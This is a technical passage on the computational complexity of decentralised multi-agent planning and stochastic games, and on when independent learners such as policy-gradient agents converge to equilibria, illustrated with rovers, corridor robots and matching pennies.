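Goldman and Zilberstein looked for easier special cases. In their running example, two rovers on a grid must meet as soon as possible. Each rover observes its own position but not the other's, and its moves sometimes fail because its wheels slip.

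The rovers have independent transitions, because each one's next position depends only on its own position and action. They also have independent observations, because what each one sees depends only on its own movements. The corridor robots do not have independent transitions, because they can jam.

With both kinds of independence, a rover in a Dec-MDP can act optimally using only its current position and the time, because its history contains no further information about the other rover. On a grid with 25 positions, a ten-step policy then needs 250 entries, while a policy based on full histories could need about 95 trillion for the last step alone. An algorithm can check the smaller policy quickly, so the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. It remains hard because the rovers share a reward, so the best choice for one still depends on what the other does.

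Goldman and Zilberstein add a goal state to the tiling construction and show that goal-oriented Dec-MDPs are still NEXP-complete. They report that the problem becomes P-complete if the rovers also have independent transitions and observations, a single meeting place and the same cost for every move. Each rover then solves an ordinary MDP to find its own quickest route, and the two routes together form the best joint policy. Single-agent planning would be safe in a strong sense here, because it would find the team optimum without coordination.

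However, the proof compares only the points lost in travel, so it holds only if the quickest route is also the most likely to get a rover there in time. Suppose each rover has ten steps and loses 1 point per step until it arrives. It can take a road that always takes five steps, or a shortcut that takes one step but strands it one time in ten. A rover loses 1.9 points on average by the shortcut and 5 by the road. If meeting is worth 1,000 points, both rovers should take the road, which earns them 990 points together, compared with an average of about 806 if both take the shortcut.

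If meeting is worth only 32 points, two rovers on the road earn 22, two on the shortcut earn about 22.1, and one on each earn 21.9. Each rover's best route then depends on the other's choice, and both taking the road is an equilibrium but not the team optimum. The result is safe when, for example, both rovers are certain to arrive in time by their quickest routes.

### Communication

If messages are free and reveal the whole state to everyone, a Dec-MDP becomes a team game, which is P-complete to solve. If the corridor robots exchange labels, for example, neither needs to reason about what the other has seen. If the pooled observations still leave the state uncertain, free communication turns the problem into a POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete to solve. These results assume a fixed number of agents, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

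Letting agents send messages at a penalty to their reward does not make the worst case easier, because the penalty can exceed any benefit from a message. The agents then stay silent and face the original Dec-POMDP. Goldman and Zilberstein's analysis also covers indirect communication, where one agent's actions affect what another observes. A general Dec-POMDP already allows this, so it is part of the NEXP-complete problem.

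*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models agents that can share information only at certain times, with probabilities that may depend on the state and the agents' actions. For example, a team might have to decide whether to leave an area where an enemy is jamming its signals. In a simulated medical evacuation lasting seven steps, the best plan scored 6.36 with intermittent communication, 3.27 with none and 6.62 with constant communication.

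These semi-decentralised problems are NEXP-complete for finite horizons if a finite table describes when the agents can communicate. They are at least as hard as Dec-POMDPs, which are the special case in which agents can never communicate. They are also no harder than NEXP, because an algorithm can still check a complete joint policy in exponential time. Al-Husseini and colleagues instead infer NEXP-completeness from their model's equivalence to a Dec-POMDP. That equivalence alone doesn't prove the result, since they also prove the model equivalent to a POMDP in which agents share everything, and such POMDPs are only PSPACE-complete. Their translations between models can add entire histories to the observations, which makes the problem much larger.

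### An equilibrium of a potential game

A one-round potential game is easy to solve from its payoff table, because an algorithm can compute the potential and pick the joint action that maximizes it. But the table for 30 drivers with two routes each has more than a billion joint actions. Hardness results for potential games therefore concern games with many players whose payoffs are described more compactly than in a full table.

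Suppose each robot in a large group must choose one of two radio channels. Each pair of robots interferes by a fixed amount if they share a channel, and each robot wants to minimise its own interference. The negative of the total interference between pairs that share a channel is an exact potential. In a pure equilibrium, no robot can reduce its interference by switching channels.

This is the problem of finding a locally maximal cut in a network, which Schäffer and Yannakakis proved PLS-complete in 1991. If the robots take turns switching whenever it helps them, they always reach an equilibrium, but in some networks this takes exponentially many switches. Finding the assignment with the least total interference is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. Both results still hold if every robot receives the potential as a shared reward, so a team game with full observation can also be hard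 when it has many agents and a short description.

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium is also PLS-complete in congestion games, another kind of potential game. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved in 2021 that the problem is CLS-complete if a randomised equilibrium is also acceptable, where CLS is the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD. Accepting randomisation may therefore make the task easier, but these results do not provide a general polynomial-time method.

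### Zero-sum games, with and without discounting

Linear programming finds an equilibrium of a one-round, two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time. Each player chooses action probabilities that maximise the expected payoff it can guarantee against every action of the opponent. This method does not extend to three players, because any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who has no choices and whose payoff cancels the sum of the other two, and finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete.

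How hard a stochastic game is to solve depends on whether the players move in turn and on how much they discount the future. Policy iteration repeatedly improves a policy until no improvement remains. When players move in turn and the discount factor is fixed, it runs in strongly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026) improved the best known bound by a logarithmic factor.

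The bound is polynomial only if the discount factor γ is fixed, because the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ). A discount factor of 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes only 50 binary digits to write, but it makes 1/(1 − γ) larger than 10¹⁵. This method gives no polynomial bound for undiscounted games, and for decades nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm even for turn-based ones.

That changed within a few months in 2026. In July, the fastest known randomised algorithms were subexponential, meaning slower than polynomial but faster than exponential, and *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) tightened the analysis of one of them. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the October release described by Fortnow included algorithms that solve stochastic games in quasipolynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. In November, *The Polynomial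 Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an optimal strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, where players move in turn and see the state.

Kalai also reported a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which is closely connected to turn-based games. *Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness* (2025) cites earlier work that reduces two kinds of turn-based game without chance to linear programming. In mean-payoff games, the players compete over a long-run average. In parity games, the winner depends on the highest-ranked position that the play visits infinitely often.

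The corridor between rival firms is not turn-based, because both robots choose at once. On the morning when East's parcel is urgent and West's is ordinary, its value V satisfies 0.99V² − 19V + 88 = 0, which gives

V = (19 − √12.52) / 1.98 ≈ 7.81

This number is irrational although every reward and probability in the game is rational, so no algorithm can output its exact value as a fraction. Shapley's method approximates it by repeatedly solving a small one-round game in each state, using the current estimates of future values. Each repetition multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 22 repetitions reduce it tenfold. For a fixed discount factor, approximation therefore takes polynomial time even when the players move simultaneously. The November result does not cover undiscounted games with simultaneous moves.

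### General-sum stochastic games

Finding a Nash equilibrium in a one-round general-sum game is already PPAD-complete for two players, so it is at least as hard in stochastic games, which include one-round games. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) proves that the problem remains in PPAD when states and discounted future rewards are added. The result covers approximate equilibria in which policies depend only on the current state and no agent could gain much by changing its policy alone, whichever state play starts from.

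They define an adjustment that leaves a joint policy unchanged exactly when it is an equilibrium. Let g(s, a) be an agent's gain from always choosing action a in state s while keeping the rest of its policy, or zero if it would not gain. The adjustment replaces the probability π(a | s) with

[π(a | s) + g(s, a)] / [1 + Σ_b g(s, b)]

The adjustment makes actions that would bring a gain more likely. A small change to the policies changes the adjusted policies by only a limited amount, so Deng and colleagues can reduce the search to a PPAD-complete problem called End of the Line. The task is to take the start of one path in an exponentially large network of paths and find any other start or end. One must exist, but following the path might take exponentially many steps.

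Finding some equilibrium is in PPAD, so it is very unlikely to be NP-hard. Other questions about the same games can be harder. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises is PSPACE-hard.

In one-round games with a payoff table, linear programming can find a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium, in polynomial time. In this equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and recommends it to the players, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. In the one-round corridor where each robot keeps its own points, the mediator could toss a coin to decide who goes first. East would average 19 points by following the recommendations, compared with 7.5 by always going and 9 by always waiting.

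In games with states, this advantage disappears if the mediator's recommendations can depend only on the current state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) that finding such a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even for two players who take turns, with a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed tolerance for error. When only one player acts in each state, the mediator has nothing to coordinate, so the coarse correlated equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium.

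The proof builds a game that imitates a circuit. In each state, a player chooses between two actions, and the probability of one action represents the value on a wire. Small groups of states act as gates, with rewards that push the player towards the gate's correct output. An equilibrium of the game therefore gives a solution to the circuit, and finding such a solution is PPAD-complete.

This proof relies on turn-based play, but the problem is PPAD-complete even if both players act in every state and one of them controls all the transitions. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues proved this in July 2026 in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*. The result holds even when each player has only two actions. The player who does not control the transitions earns a reward for matching the controller's action, which copies a wire's value from one player to the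 other. Differences in future value then give the controller an incentive to choose the action that the gate requires.

This hardness result requires both players to influence rewards. If one player controls only the transitions and the others control only the rewards, the problem is in P, because the others can settle on an equilibrium in each state separately and the controller then solves an ordinary MDP. Farina and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm exists for single-controller games if the mediator has a memory, so that it can make one random draw at the start and use it to choose complete policies for both players. Policies that may change with the time step also avoid the hardness, even in general stochastic games.

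Both papers prove hardness at a fixed tolerance without further assumptions when players must have little to gain from every state. If players must have little to gain only on average over starting states, the proofs rely on PCP for PPAD, a conjecture about circuits in which a small fraction of gates may fail. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a PCP theorem for PPAD among the October 2026 results. If that theorem covers the form of the conjecture used in these papers, their conclusions no longer need the assumption.

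### The results together, and typical cases

The table assumes a fixed number of agents and full tables of rewards and transitions, except for congestion games.

| Class | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MDP, finite horizon | Best policy | P-complete |
| Team game, finite horizon | Team optimum | P-complete |
| POMDP, finite horizon | Best policy | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP, two or more agents, finite horizon | Best joint policy | NEXP-complete |
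| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, finite horizon | Best joint policy | NP-complete |
| The same, with one goal, equal costs and certain arrival by the quickest routes | Best joint policy | P-complete |
| Semi-decentralised POMDP, finite horizon | Best joint policy | NEXP-complete |
| Congestion game, many players | Pure equilibrium | PLS-complete |
| Congestion game, many players | Any equilibrium | CLS-complete |
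| Two-player zero-sum game, one round | Equilibrium | Polynomial time |
| Zero-sum stochastic game, turn-based | Optimal strategies | Strongly polynomial for fixed γ; polynomial without discounting since November 2026 |
| Zero-sum stochastic game, simultaneous moves, fixed γ | Approximate value | Polynomial time |
| General-sum game, one round | Nash equilibrium of two players | PPAD-complete |
| General-sum game, one round | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Polynomial time |
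| General-sum stochastic game, discounted | Approximate stationary Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium | PPAD-complete |

A proof of NEXP-completeness shows that some Dec-POMDPs, such as those built from tiling problems, are extremely hard, but not how common they are or whether a particular warehouse resembles them. Warehouse agents rarely need a million separate answers that must all agree. Al-Husseini and colleagues report that an exact algorithm solved a standard two-agent benchmark over ten steps in 271 seconds, although the ten-step problem has about 10⁹⁷⁶ deterministic joint policies. The same algorithm took 6 seconds for nine steps, so small benchmarks can be manageable but quickly become difficult as steps are added.

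Separate learners can fail even when a problem is in P. A computer can solve Garrido-Merchán's three-action team game immediately, but two agents learning separately can still miss the team optimum.

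## Convergence theorems where interests align

Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2021 that agents learning separately in a Markov potential game reach an approximate equilibrium if each runs policy gradient. This standard single-agent method adjusts the probabilities in a policy in the direction that raises its value fastest. The theorem is the best support for Yang and Wang's claim that single-agent learning is safe when interests align, but it doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one.

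### Why separate gradient steps work

Each agent i works out how its own value responds to its own policy and takes a small step:

πᵢ ← Proj[πᵢ + η ∇ᵢVᵢ(π)]

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's policy, η is the learning rate, and Proj moves the result to the nearest valid policy, since probabilities can't be negative and must sum to 1. All agents update at the same time. The proof has four steps:

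1. Each agent's gradient equals the potential's. In a Markov potential game Vᵢ(π) = Φ(π) + Uᵢ(π₋ᵢ), and agent i's policy does not affect the second term. So ∇ᵢVᵢ = ∇ᵢΦ.
2. The separate updates add up to one ascent. Proj treats each agent's policy separately, so the agents' updates produce the same joint policy as a single gradient step on Φ by a central planner. No agent needs to know Φ.
3. The ascent reaches a near-stationary point, where no small change of policy raises Φ by much. Φ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, with β = 2nγA/(1 − γ)³ for n agents with at most A actions each. If η = 1/β, a step of length d raises Φ by at least βd²/2. Φ is bounded, so the agents cannot keep taking long steps.
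4. A near-stationary point is a near-equilibrium. With the others' policies fixed, each agent faces an MDP, and in an MDP a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. An approximate version also holds. If small changes help only slightly, the best possible change doesn't help much either.

The last step does not use the potential. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2021) shows that equilibria and stationary policies coincide in stochastic games generally. A potential matters because it makes the agents climb the same function. In the corridor between rival firms, every gain for East is a loss for West, so their steps do not together climb any function.

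### How long it takes

With exact gradients, one of the first T joint policies is an ε-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, if

T = 16nγD²SAΦₘₐₓ / [(1 − γ)⁵ε²]

where S is the number of states and Φₘₐₓ bounds the potential. D is the mismatch coefficient, the largest factor by which any joint policy can visit a state more often than the starting distribution does. Halving ε takes four times as many steps.

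The constants are so large that, for two agents with two actions each, two states, γ = 0.9, D = 2, Φₘₐₓ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 46 billion steps.

Learning can be much faster in practice. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight agents that each chose one of four facilities and earned more when more agents chose the same one. If more than four chose the same facility, the game moved to a state with much lower rewards, and it returned only when the agents spread out evenly. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split four and four between the two best facilities, avoiding the bad state. Their learning rate was 0.0001, more than 6,000 times the rate in the theorem, though learning did not converge consistently at 0.001. The theorem may not cover this game, because crowding affects the next state, which violates condition C1.

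Real agents must estimate their gradients from the rewards they receive. These estimates give extra weight to rarely taken actions, so they become very noisy when a policy almost never tries some action. Leonardos and colleagues therefore make each agent choose at random some fraction of the time. Their bound on the number of updates required to reach error ε grows with the noise divided by ε⁴, and the noise grows as exploration shrinks. With an exploration rate of ε², the bound is of order 1/ε⁶. Reducing the error tenfold therefore multiplies the bound by a million, compared with 100 when gradients are exact.

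Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object in *Provable Policy Gradient Methods for Average-Reward Markov Potential Games* that the 2021 proof bounds the policy that the true gradient would have produced, whereas the agents follow an estimated gradient. They call the first policy a "shadow policy" and also bound its distance from the policy the agents use. Their proof gives a bound of roughly 1/ε⁵ samples for games in which agents maximize their long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum.

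That result needs every joint policy to keep visiting every state. The corridor violates this, because two robots that always wait never leave their starting state. The sample bound also grows with the seventh power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by at least 128.

Convergence does not require an exact potential. For weighted potentials, Leonardos and colleagues get the same rates up to a constant. For ordinal potentials, they argue that learning still converges eventually if the potential is differentiable, but they give no rate.

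### Natural gradients and large games

An ordinary gradient step in a state is proportional to how often the agents visit that state, so their policies change slowly in states they rarely visit. Natural policy gradient removes this factor. It multiplies each action's probability by an amount that depends on how much better the action is than the agent's current average, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

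*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges In Markov Potential Games* proves that, with constant learning rates, the agents' policies converge. This is stronger than guaranteeing that some joint policy during learning was close to an equilibrium, since the agents may not know which one. Different starting policies can lead to equilibria with different values, so the proof could not simply reuse the single-agent argument.

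*Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023) improves the bound on the number of steps needed to reach error ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, so halving the error only doubles that number. The faster rate applies to the average gap from equilibrium over time, after a finite initial period. It requires exact policy evaluation and a suboptimality gap, which roughly means that each agent's best action stays clearly better than its second best as learning approaches its limit.

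Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, also remove the weighting by visits but keep a projected update like the original. With exact gradients, their method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, a bound that does not explicitly depend on the number of states. When the state space is too large for a table, they assume that each agent's action values are a weighted sum of known features, which would not hold if the features were poorly chosen. Under this assumption, agents can learn from on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples, even with infinitely many states.

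The number of states can still matter indirectly, through the mismatch coefficient. Suppose play starts in one of 1,000 states uniformly at random, and some joint policy moves to a particular state in one step and stays there. With γ = 0.9, that state's share of discounted visits is about 900 times its starting probability, so the mismatch coefficient is at least 900. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, identifies this coefficient as a weakness of earlier bounds and removes it.

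Ding and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches an approximate equilibrium in both team games and two-player zero-sum games, even when the agents don't know which they are playing. Their proof does not cover every Markov potential game.

### When the potential is only approximate

Guo and colleagues extended gradient methods to Markov α-potential games, where an agent's gain from changing only its own policy differs from the change in a potential function by at most α. Their agents need exact action values. Etesami's agents observe the state and their own costs, but not the other agents' actions, policies or costs.

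Etesami measures success by Nash regret, the average over time of how much an agent could have gained by deviating. In the episodic version, all agents keep their policies fixed while they collect samples, and then update. Their regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) over T rounds of learning, so halving it takes 16 times as long. In the online version, each agent receives one cost per time step and immediately updates its policy for the current state. Regret then shrinks more slowly, as about T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as long. Maheshwari and colleagues had earlier proved that agents with similarly limited information eventually converge in exact Markov potential games, but did not give a rate.

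These rates describe only the part of the regret that disappears. Three other errors remain however long the agents learn:

- The potential is inexact, by up to α.
- The agents' estimates may have a fixed bias.
- One agent's change of action may alter the probabilities of the next state.

The last error can remain even if the potential is exact. It is small when thousands of drivers share a road network, because one driver hardly affects traffic. In the corridor it is as large as possible, because one robot's choice can fully determine the next state. Etesami's general bound therefore suits large populations better than small teams.

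Etesami gets a tighter regret bound when the potential is the long-run value of some reward function. The inexact potential then adds only α to the regret, whereas the general online analysis multiplies α by other factors. Team games with small individual differences in reward meet this condition because the team's long-run value can serve as the potential.

### When agents cannot see the state

All of these theorems assume that every agent sees the state. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove a version for agents with partial views, in the setting described earlier where only the rewards link the agents' separate states. The agents learn without communicating. They estimate a model from recent observations and actions, then gradually improve their policies within it.

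How much history agents need depends on how quickly old information becomes irrelevant. If each new action and observation at least halves any disagreement between two beliefs about the state, seven updates reduce it to below 1%. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent's memory of its last eight observations and seven actions can take 32,768 forms. If each update removes only 10% of the disagreement, getting below 1% takes 44 updates, and the memory can take about 6 × 10²⁶ forms.

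For a fixed rate of forgetting, the computation and the number of samples are quasi-polynomial. They also don't grow exponentially with the number of agents, unlike in earlier methods that pool information. The proof also assumes concentrability, which limits how unevenly the agents visit the possible histories.

Jordan and Kamgarpour's result covers Dec-POMDPs with separate dynamics, where finding the best joint policy is NP-complete even when each agent sees its own component of the state perfectly. It doesn't contradict that hardness result, because the agents find only an approximate equilibrium, which can be much worse than the best joint policy.

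### The equilibrium may be a bad one

Consider a one-round team game with two agents and two actions. Both agents receive 10 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. If East chooses A with probability p and West with probability q, the shared reward is

u = 10pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If West chooses A with probability q, East's expected reward is 10q from A and 1 − q from B. East therefore moves towards A only if q > 1/11. The same is true for West, given East's probability of choosing A.

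Suppose both agents start with a 5% probability of choosing A. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update reduces it to 2.75% and the second to zero. Both now choose B and earn 1, and neither can gain by switching alone. If they start at 10% instead, just above 1/11, they reach A in 11 updates and earn 10. The convergence theorem holds in both cases.

If both agents start at exactly 1/11, they stay there. This is also an equilibrium, but it gives them only 10/11, less than either pure equilibrium. Even very small disturbances push them away from it.

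Random exploration does little to help a pair that has settled on B. An agent that chooses at random a fraction e of the time plays A with probability at least e/2, so exploration alone gets the pair to switch to A only if e exceeds 2/11, about 18%. The exploration rate in Leonardos and colleagues' proof shrinks as the desired precision increases.

Starting both agents at 50% leads to A in this game, but doesn't work in general. Suppose eight agents each choose A or B. The team earns 10 if all choose A, and otherwise earns the fraction of agents that chose B. If everyone starts at 50%, the other seven all choose A only one time in 128. Choosing A therefore raises an agent's expected reward by about 0.08 through the chance of earning 10, but lowers it by 0.125 by reducing the fraction that chose B. All eight learn B, and the team earns 1 instead of 10.

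Economists measure such losses by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best achievable total reward to the total in the worst equilibrium. In the two-agent game, the worst equilibrium is the randomised one, which gives a ratio of 11. Leonardos and colleagues left open how to bound the price of anarchy for Markov potential games. *Convergence And Price Of Anarchy Guarantees Of The Softmax Policy Gradient* extends the measure to these games, but no bound can hold for all of them, because raising the reward of 10 in the two-agent game increases the ratio without limit.

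The prisoner's dilemma has an exact potential, so the theorem applies, but its only equilibrium is mutual defection. Defecting always gains a player at least 1 point, so both players' probability of cooperating falls to zero from every starting point. This is worse than the 10-and-1 game, where better starting policies can help the team.

### Learning rules that reach the team optimum

Some learning rules do guarantee a team optimum, but they need more information or more coordination than ordinary single-agent algorithms.

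Wang and Sandholm proved in 2002 that agents can learn a team optimum in a team game with states if they observe one another's actions. In the 10-and-1 game, each agent could then record the reward for every pair of actions and see that both choosing A is best. If there are several optima, the agents settle on one through adaptive play, in which each agent responds to a sample of recent joint actions. The drawback is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

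Distributed Q-learning doesn't require agents to see each other's actions. An agent raises its estimate for an action when the result is better than expected and ignores worse results, assuming a teammate was experimenting. After both agents have tried A together once, each keeps an estimate of 10 for A. Yongacoglu and colleagues note that this rule has a convergence proof for teams whose rewards and transitions are deterministic, but performs poorly when they are random. For example, if choosing B together gave a reward of 20 one time in 20 and nothing otherwise, the average reward would still be 1, but optimistic agents would keep an estimate of 20 for B and prefer it to A.

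Arslan and Yüksel's 2017 algorithm copes with randomness by dividing time into long phases. During a phase each agent keeps its policy fixed, apart from occasional experiments, so the others face a nearly stationary MDP and can use Q-learning to evaluate their options. Between phases, an agent that has found a better reply may switch to it. The agents reach an equilibrium in any weakly acyclic game, which includes all team games. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every deterministic joint policy, some sequence of improving switches by single agents leads to an equilibrium. But the algorithm doesn't guarantee the team optimum. If both agents choose B in the 10-and-1 game, neither switches, because B is the best reply to B.

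Yongacoglu and colleagues, including Arslan and Yüksel, changed the rule for switching. Each agent uses a window of its recent scores to estimate the best score it can hope for, called its aspiration level. It searches more widely when its latest score falls below that level. An agent with a 10 in its window therefore searches more widely after scoring 1, even though no change by that agent alone would help.

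Their algorithm was the first proven to lead independent learners to the team optimum in games with random transitions. Each agent uses only the state, its own actions and its own costs. The guarantee also covers common interest games as they define them, but these don't include the prisoner's dilemma, so the algorithm doesn't help agents escape mutual defection.

The main result is probabilistic, because agents have to keep experimenting in case a better joint policy exists. A variant with preset aspiration levels converges with probability one, but only if the levels separate the optimal joint policies from the rest. In the 10-and-1 game, any level between 1 and 10 works. Agents with a level below 1 might settle for B, and agents with a level above 10 would never be satisfied. Choosing a suitable level in an unfamiliar game requires knowing roughly how good the optimum is.

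The search can also take a very long time. Two agents with five actions in each of ten states have about 95 trillion deterministic joint policies. If only one is optimal and both agents draw new policies at random until they are satisfied, they need about 95 trillion phases on average, each long enough to evaluate a policy. A smarter search could do better in many games, but finding the team optimum is NP-hard in some team games with many agents and a short description, so no learning rule is likely to be fast in all of them.

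## Convergence theorems where interests oppose or mix

In a Markov potential game, independent learners reach an equilibrium because their updates all increase the same function. Players with opposed interests share no such function. Their equilibria are better than those of a team game in several ways, but independent learners may circle an equilibrium without reaching it.

### What a two-player zero-sum game guarantees

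Let V(x, y) be the first player's long-run value when the players use policies x and y. Shapley proved in 1953 that it makes no difference which player commits to a policy first:

max over x of min over y of V(x, y) = min over y of max over x of V(x, y) = v

The number v is the minimax value of the game. The first player has a policy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, even one that knows the policy. The second player has a policy that holds the first to at most v.

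All equilibria therefore have the same value, and players can combine policies from different equilibria. If East takes its policy from one equilibrium and West from another, East earns at least v and at most v, so the new pair is also an equilibrium. In the corridor team, however, the same kind of exchange led to a jam at every step.

A policy with this guarantee can miss higher payoffs against a weak opponent. In the corridor between rival firms, East's equilibrium policy earns 7.8 points whatever West does, even if West always waits and East could earn 11 by always going. The guarantee also covers only policies at or near equilibrium, and human players have beaten very strong Go programs by exploiting their weaknesses.

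### Shapley's operator and minimax-Q

Shapley's method for computing v repeatedly solves a one-round game in each state. Each repetition turns the current estimates V of the states' values into new ones:

(TV)(s) = val[R(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)]

Here a and b are the players' actions, and val is the minimax value of the one-round game whose payoffs are in brackets. In an MDP, the same formula has a maximum instead of val.

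Barakat proves that T is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of estimates closer together. If two payoff tables differ by at most d in every cell, their minimax values also differ by at most d. Estimates of future values enter the table multiplied by γ, so an error of d in the old estimates causes an error of at most γd in the new ones. T therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it.

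In the rival firms' corridor, suppose the values after the first crossing are already known. East's payoffs are then 11 if only East goes, 8 if only West goes, and 0.9V if both do the same thing. The estimates of V start at 0 and then become 4.63, 6.62, 7.41 and 7.69, approaching 7.81.

Littman's minimax-Q learns these values without knowing R or P. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a, o) for each state, own action and opponent's action. After each step it makes the update

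Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α[r + γV(s′)]

and then uses linear programming to find the minimax value and policy of the one-round game with payoffs Q(s, ·, ·). An agent running minimax-Q has to see its opponent's actions and know that the game is zero-sum, so this is not independent learning in the strict sense.

In principle, the training opponent affects how fast minimax-Q learns but not the policy it ends with. In Littman's soccer game, however, a minimax-Q policy trained for a million steps against a random opponent won only 35% of its games against a challenger trained to beat it. An optimal policy would have broken even, so the learning had not converged. The policy's caution also made it slower against weak opponents. Against a random player, it completed 6,500 games in 100,000 steps, while a policy trained by ordinary Q-learning against the same player completed 11,300. Both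 won more than 99% of their games.

### Why independent learners spiral away

Independent learning can fail even with one state and exact gradients, as in matching pennies. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise, so its average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The first player's gradient is 4q − 2, and the second player's is 2 − 4p. The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2.

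With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, simultaneous gradient steps give:

| Update | p | q | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.420 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.386 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.366 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.453 | 0.363 | 0.145 |

The gradients always point at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current policies. With infinitely small steps, the players would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Any finite step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. In *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024) calculate that each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 16η², where η is the learning rate. A smaller η slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it. In the example, p reaches zero at the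 24th update, and from then on the players cycle around the edge of the square of possible policies.

This fails the first kind of safety because learning never converges. The players' average policies could be close to equilibrium while the policy each one actually plays is easy to exploit.

### Repairs, and what each one guarantees

A no-regret algorithm eventually does as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. If both players in a one-round zero-sum game use such algorithms, their average play approaches equilibrium.

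Fictitious play also works through averages. Each player assumes that its opponent's past frequencies will continue and plays a best response to them, which requires players to observe one another's actions. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2024) note in *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* that fictitious play reaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games, but not necessarily in zero-sum games with more players. In matching pennies, a best response is usually to play heads or tails with certainty, so the frequencies approach one half even though players rarely choose at random.

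Averaging is less reliable in games with several states, because long-run value is not a convex function of a player's policy. For example, one policy may reach a goal by a left path and another by a right path. An agent that averages them state by state may start down one path and then take a turn meant for the other.

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) fixes this by making one player learn much more slowly than the other. The fast player then stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect improves its own worst case. Each player sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. For a target error ε, the slow player's learning rate is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε^6. If the constants of proportionality are equal and ε = 0.1, the slow player learns about 32,000 times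 more slowly than the fast one.

After a polynomial number of episodes, the slow player's policies are within ε of the minimax value on average. A policy drawn at random from its training history therefore meets that bound in expectation, but the last policy may not. The guarantee does not cover the fast player, though a second run with the roles reversed would provide one for that player. The players must also agree beforehand who will be slow, which may be difficult for competitors such as rival firms.

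Optimistic updates use the same rule for both players. Each player replaces its current gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one, a simple forecast of the next gradient. In matching pennies, with the same start and learning rate as the plain method, the distances from equilibrium after the first five updates are 0.108, 0.105, 0.096, 0.086 and 0.077. By the 24th update, when the plain method reaches the edge, the distance is about 0.009. This improvement holds for the last policy itself, so averaging is unnecessary.

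Optimistic methods are harder to justify in games with states. Daskalakis and colleagues found that the extragradient method, a close relative, converged in their experiments on small stochastic games, but they left proving convergence as an open problem. They showed that the condition behind the usual convergence proofs fails even in a game with one state and some chance of stopping each round.

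In 2021, Sayin and colleagues proposed a decentralised form of Q-learning in which both players update their estimates for their own actions quickly and their estimates of each state's value slowly. While the state values barely change, the players are learning a one-round game in each state, so over time they approximate Shapley's operator. Neither player has a special role or needs to see the other's actions. Sayin and colleagues proved that the players' value estimates converge, but did not give a rate.

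### Harmonic games

Harmonic games extend this kind of conflict to many players. Legacci and colleagues call a game harmonic if each player's actions can be given positive weights such that, at every joint action, the weighted gains from all single-player deviations sum to zero. Candogan and colleagues' earlier definition is the special case where all the weights are equal.

Every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions is harmonic in this broader sense. In the one-round corridor between rival firms, for example, the weights are 8 for East going and 11 for East waiting, and the reverse for West. Dividing these weights by 19 gives the equilibrium probabilities, so East goes with probability 8/19 and West with probability 11/19. With equal weights, the same game has a potential part.

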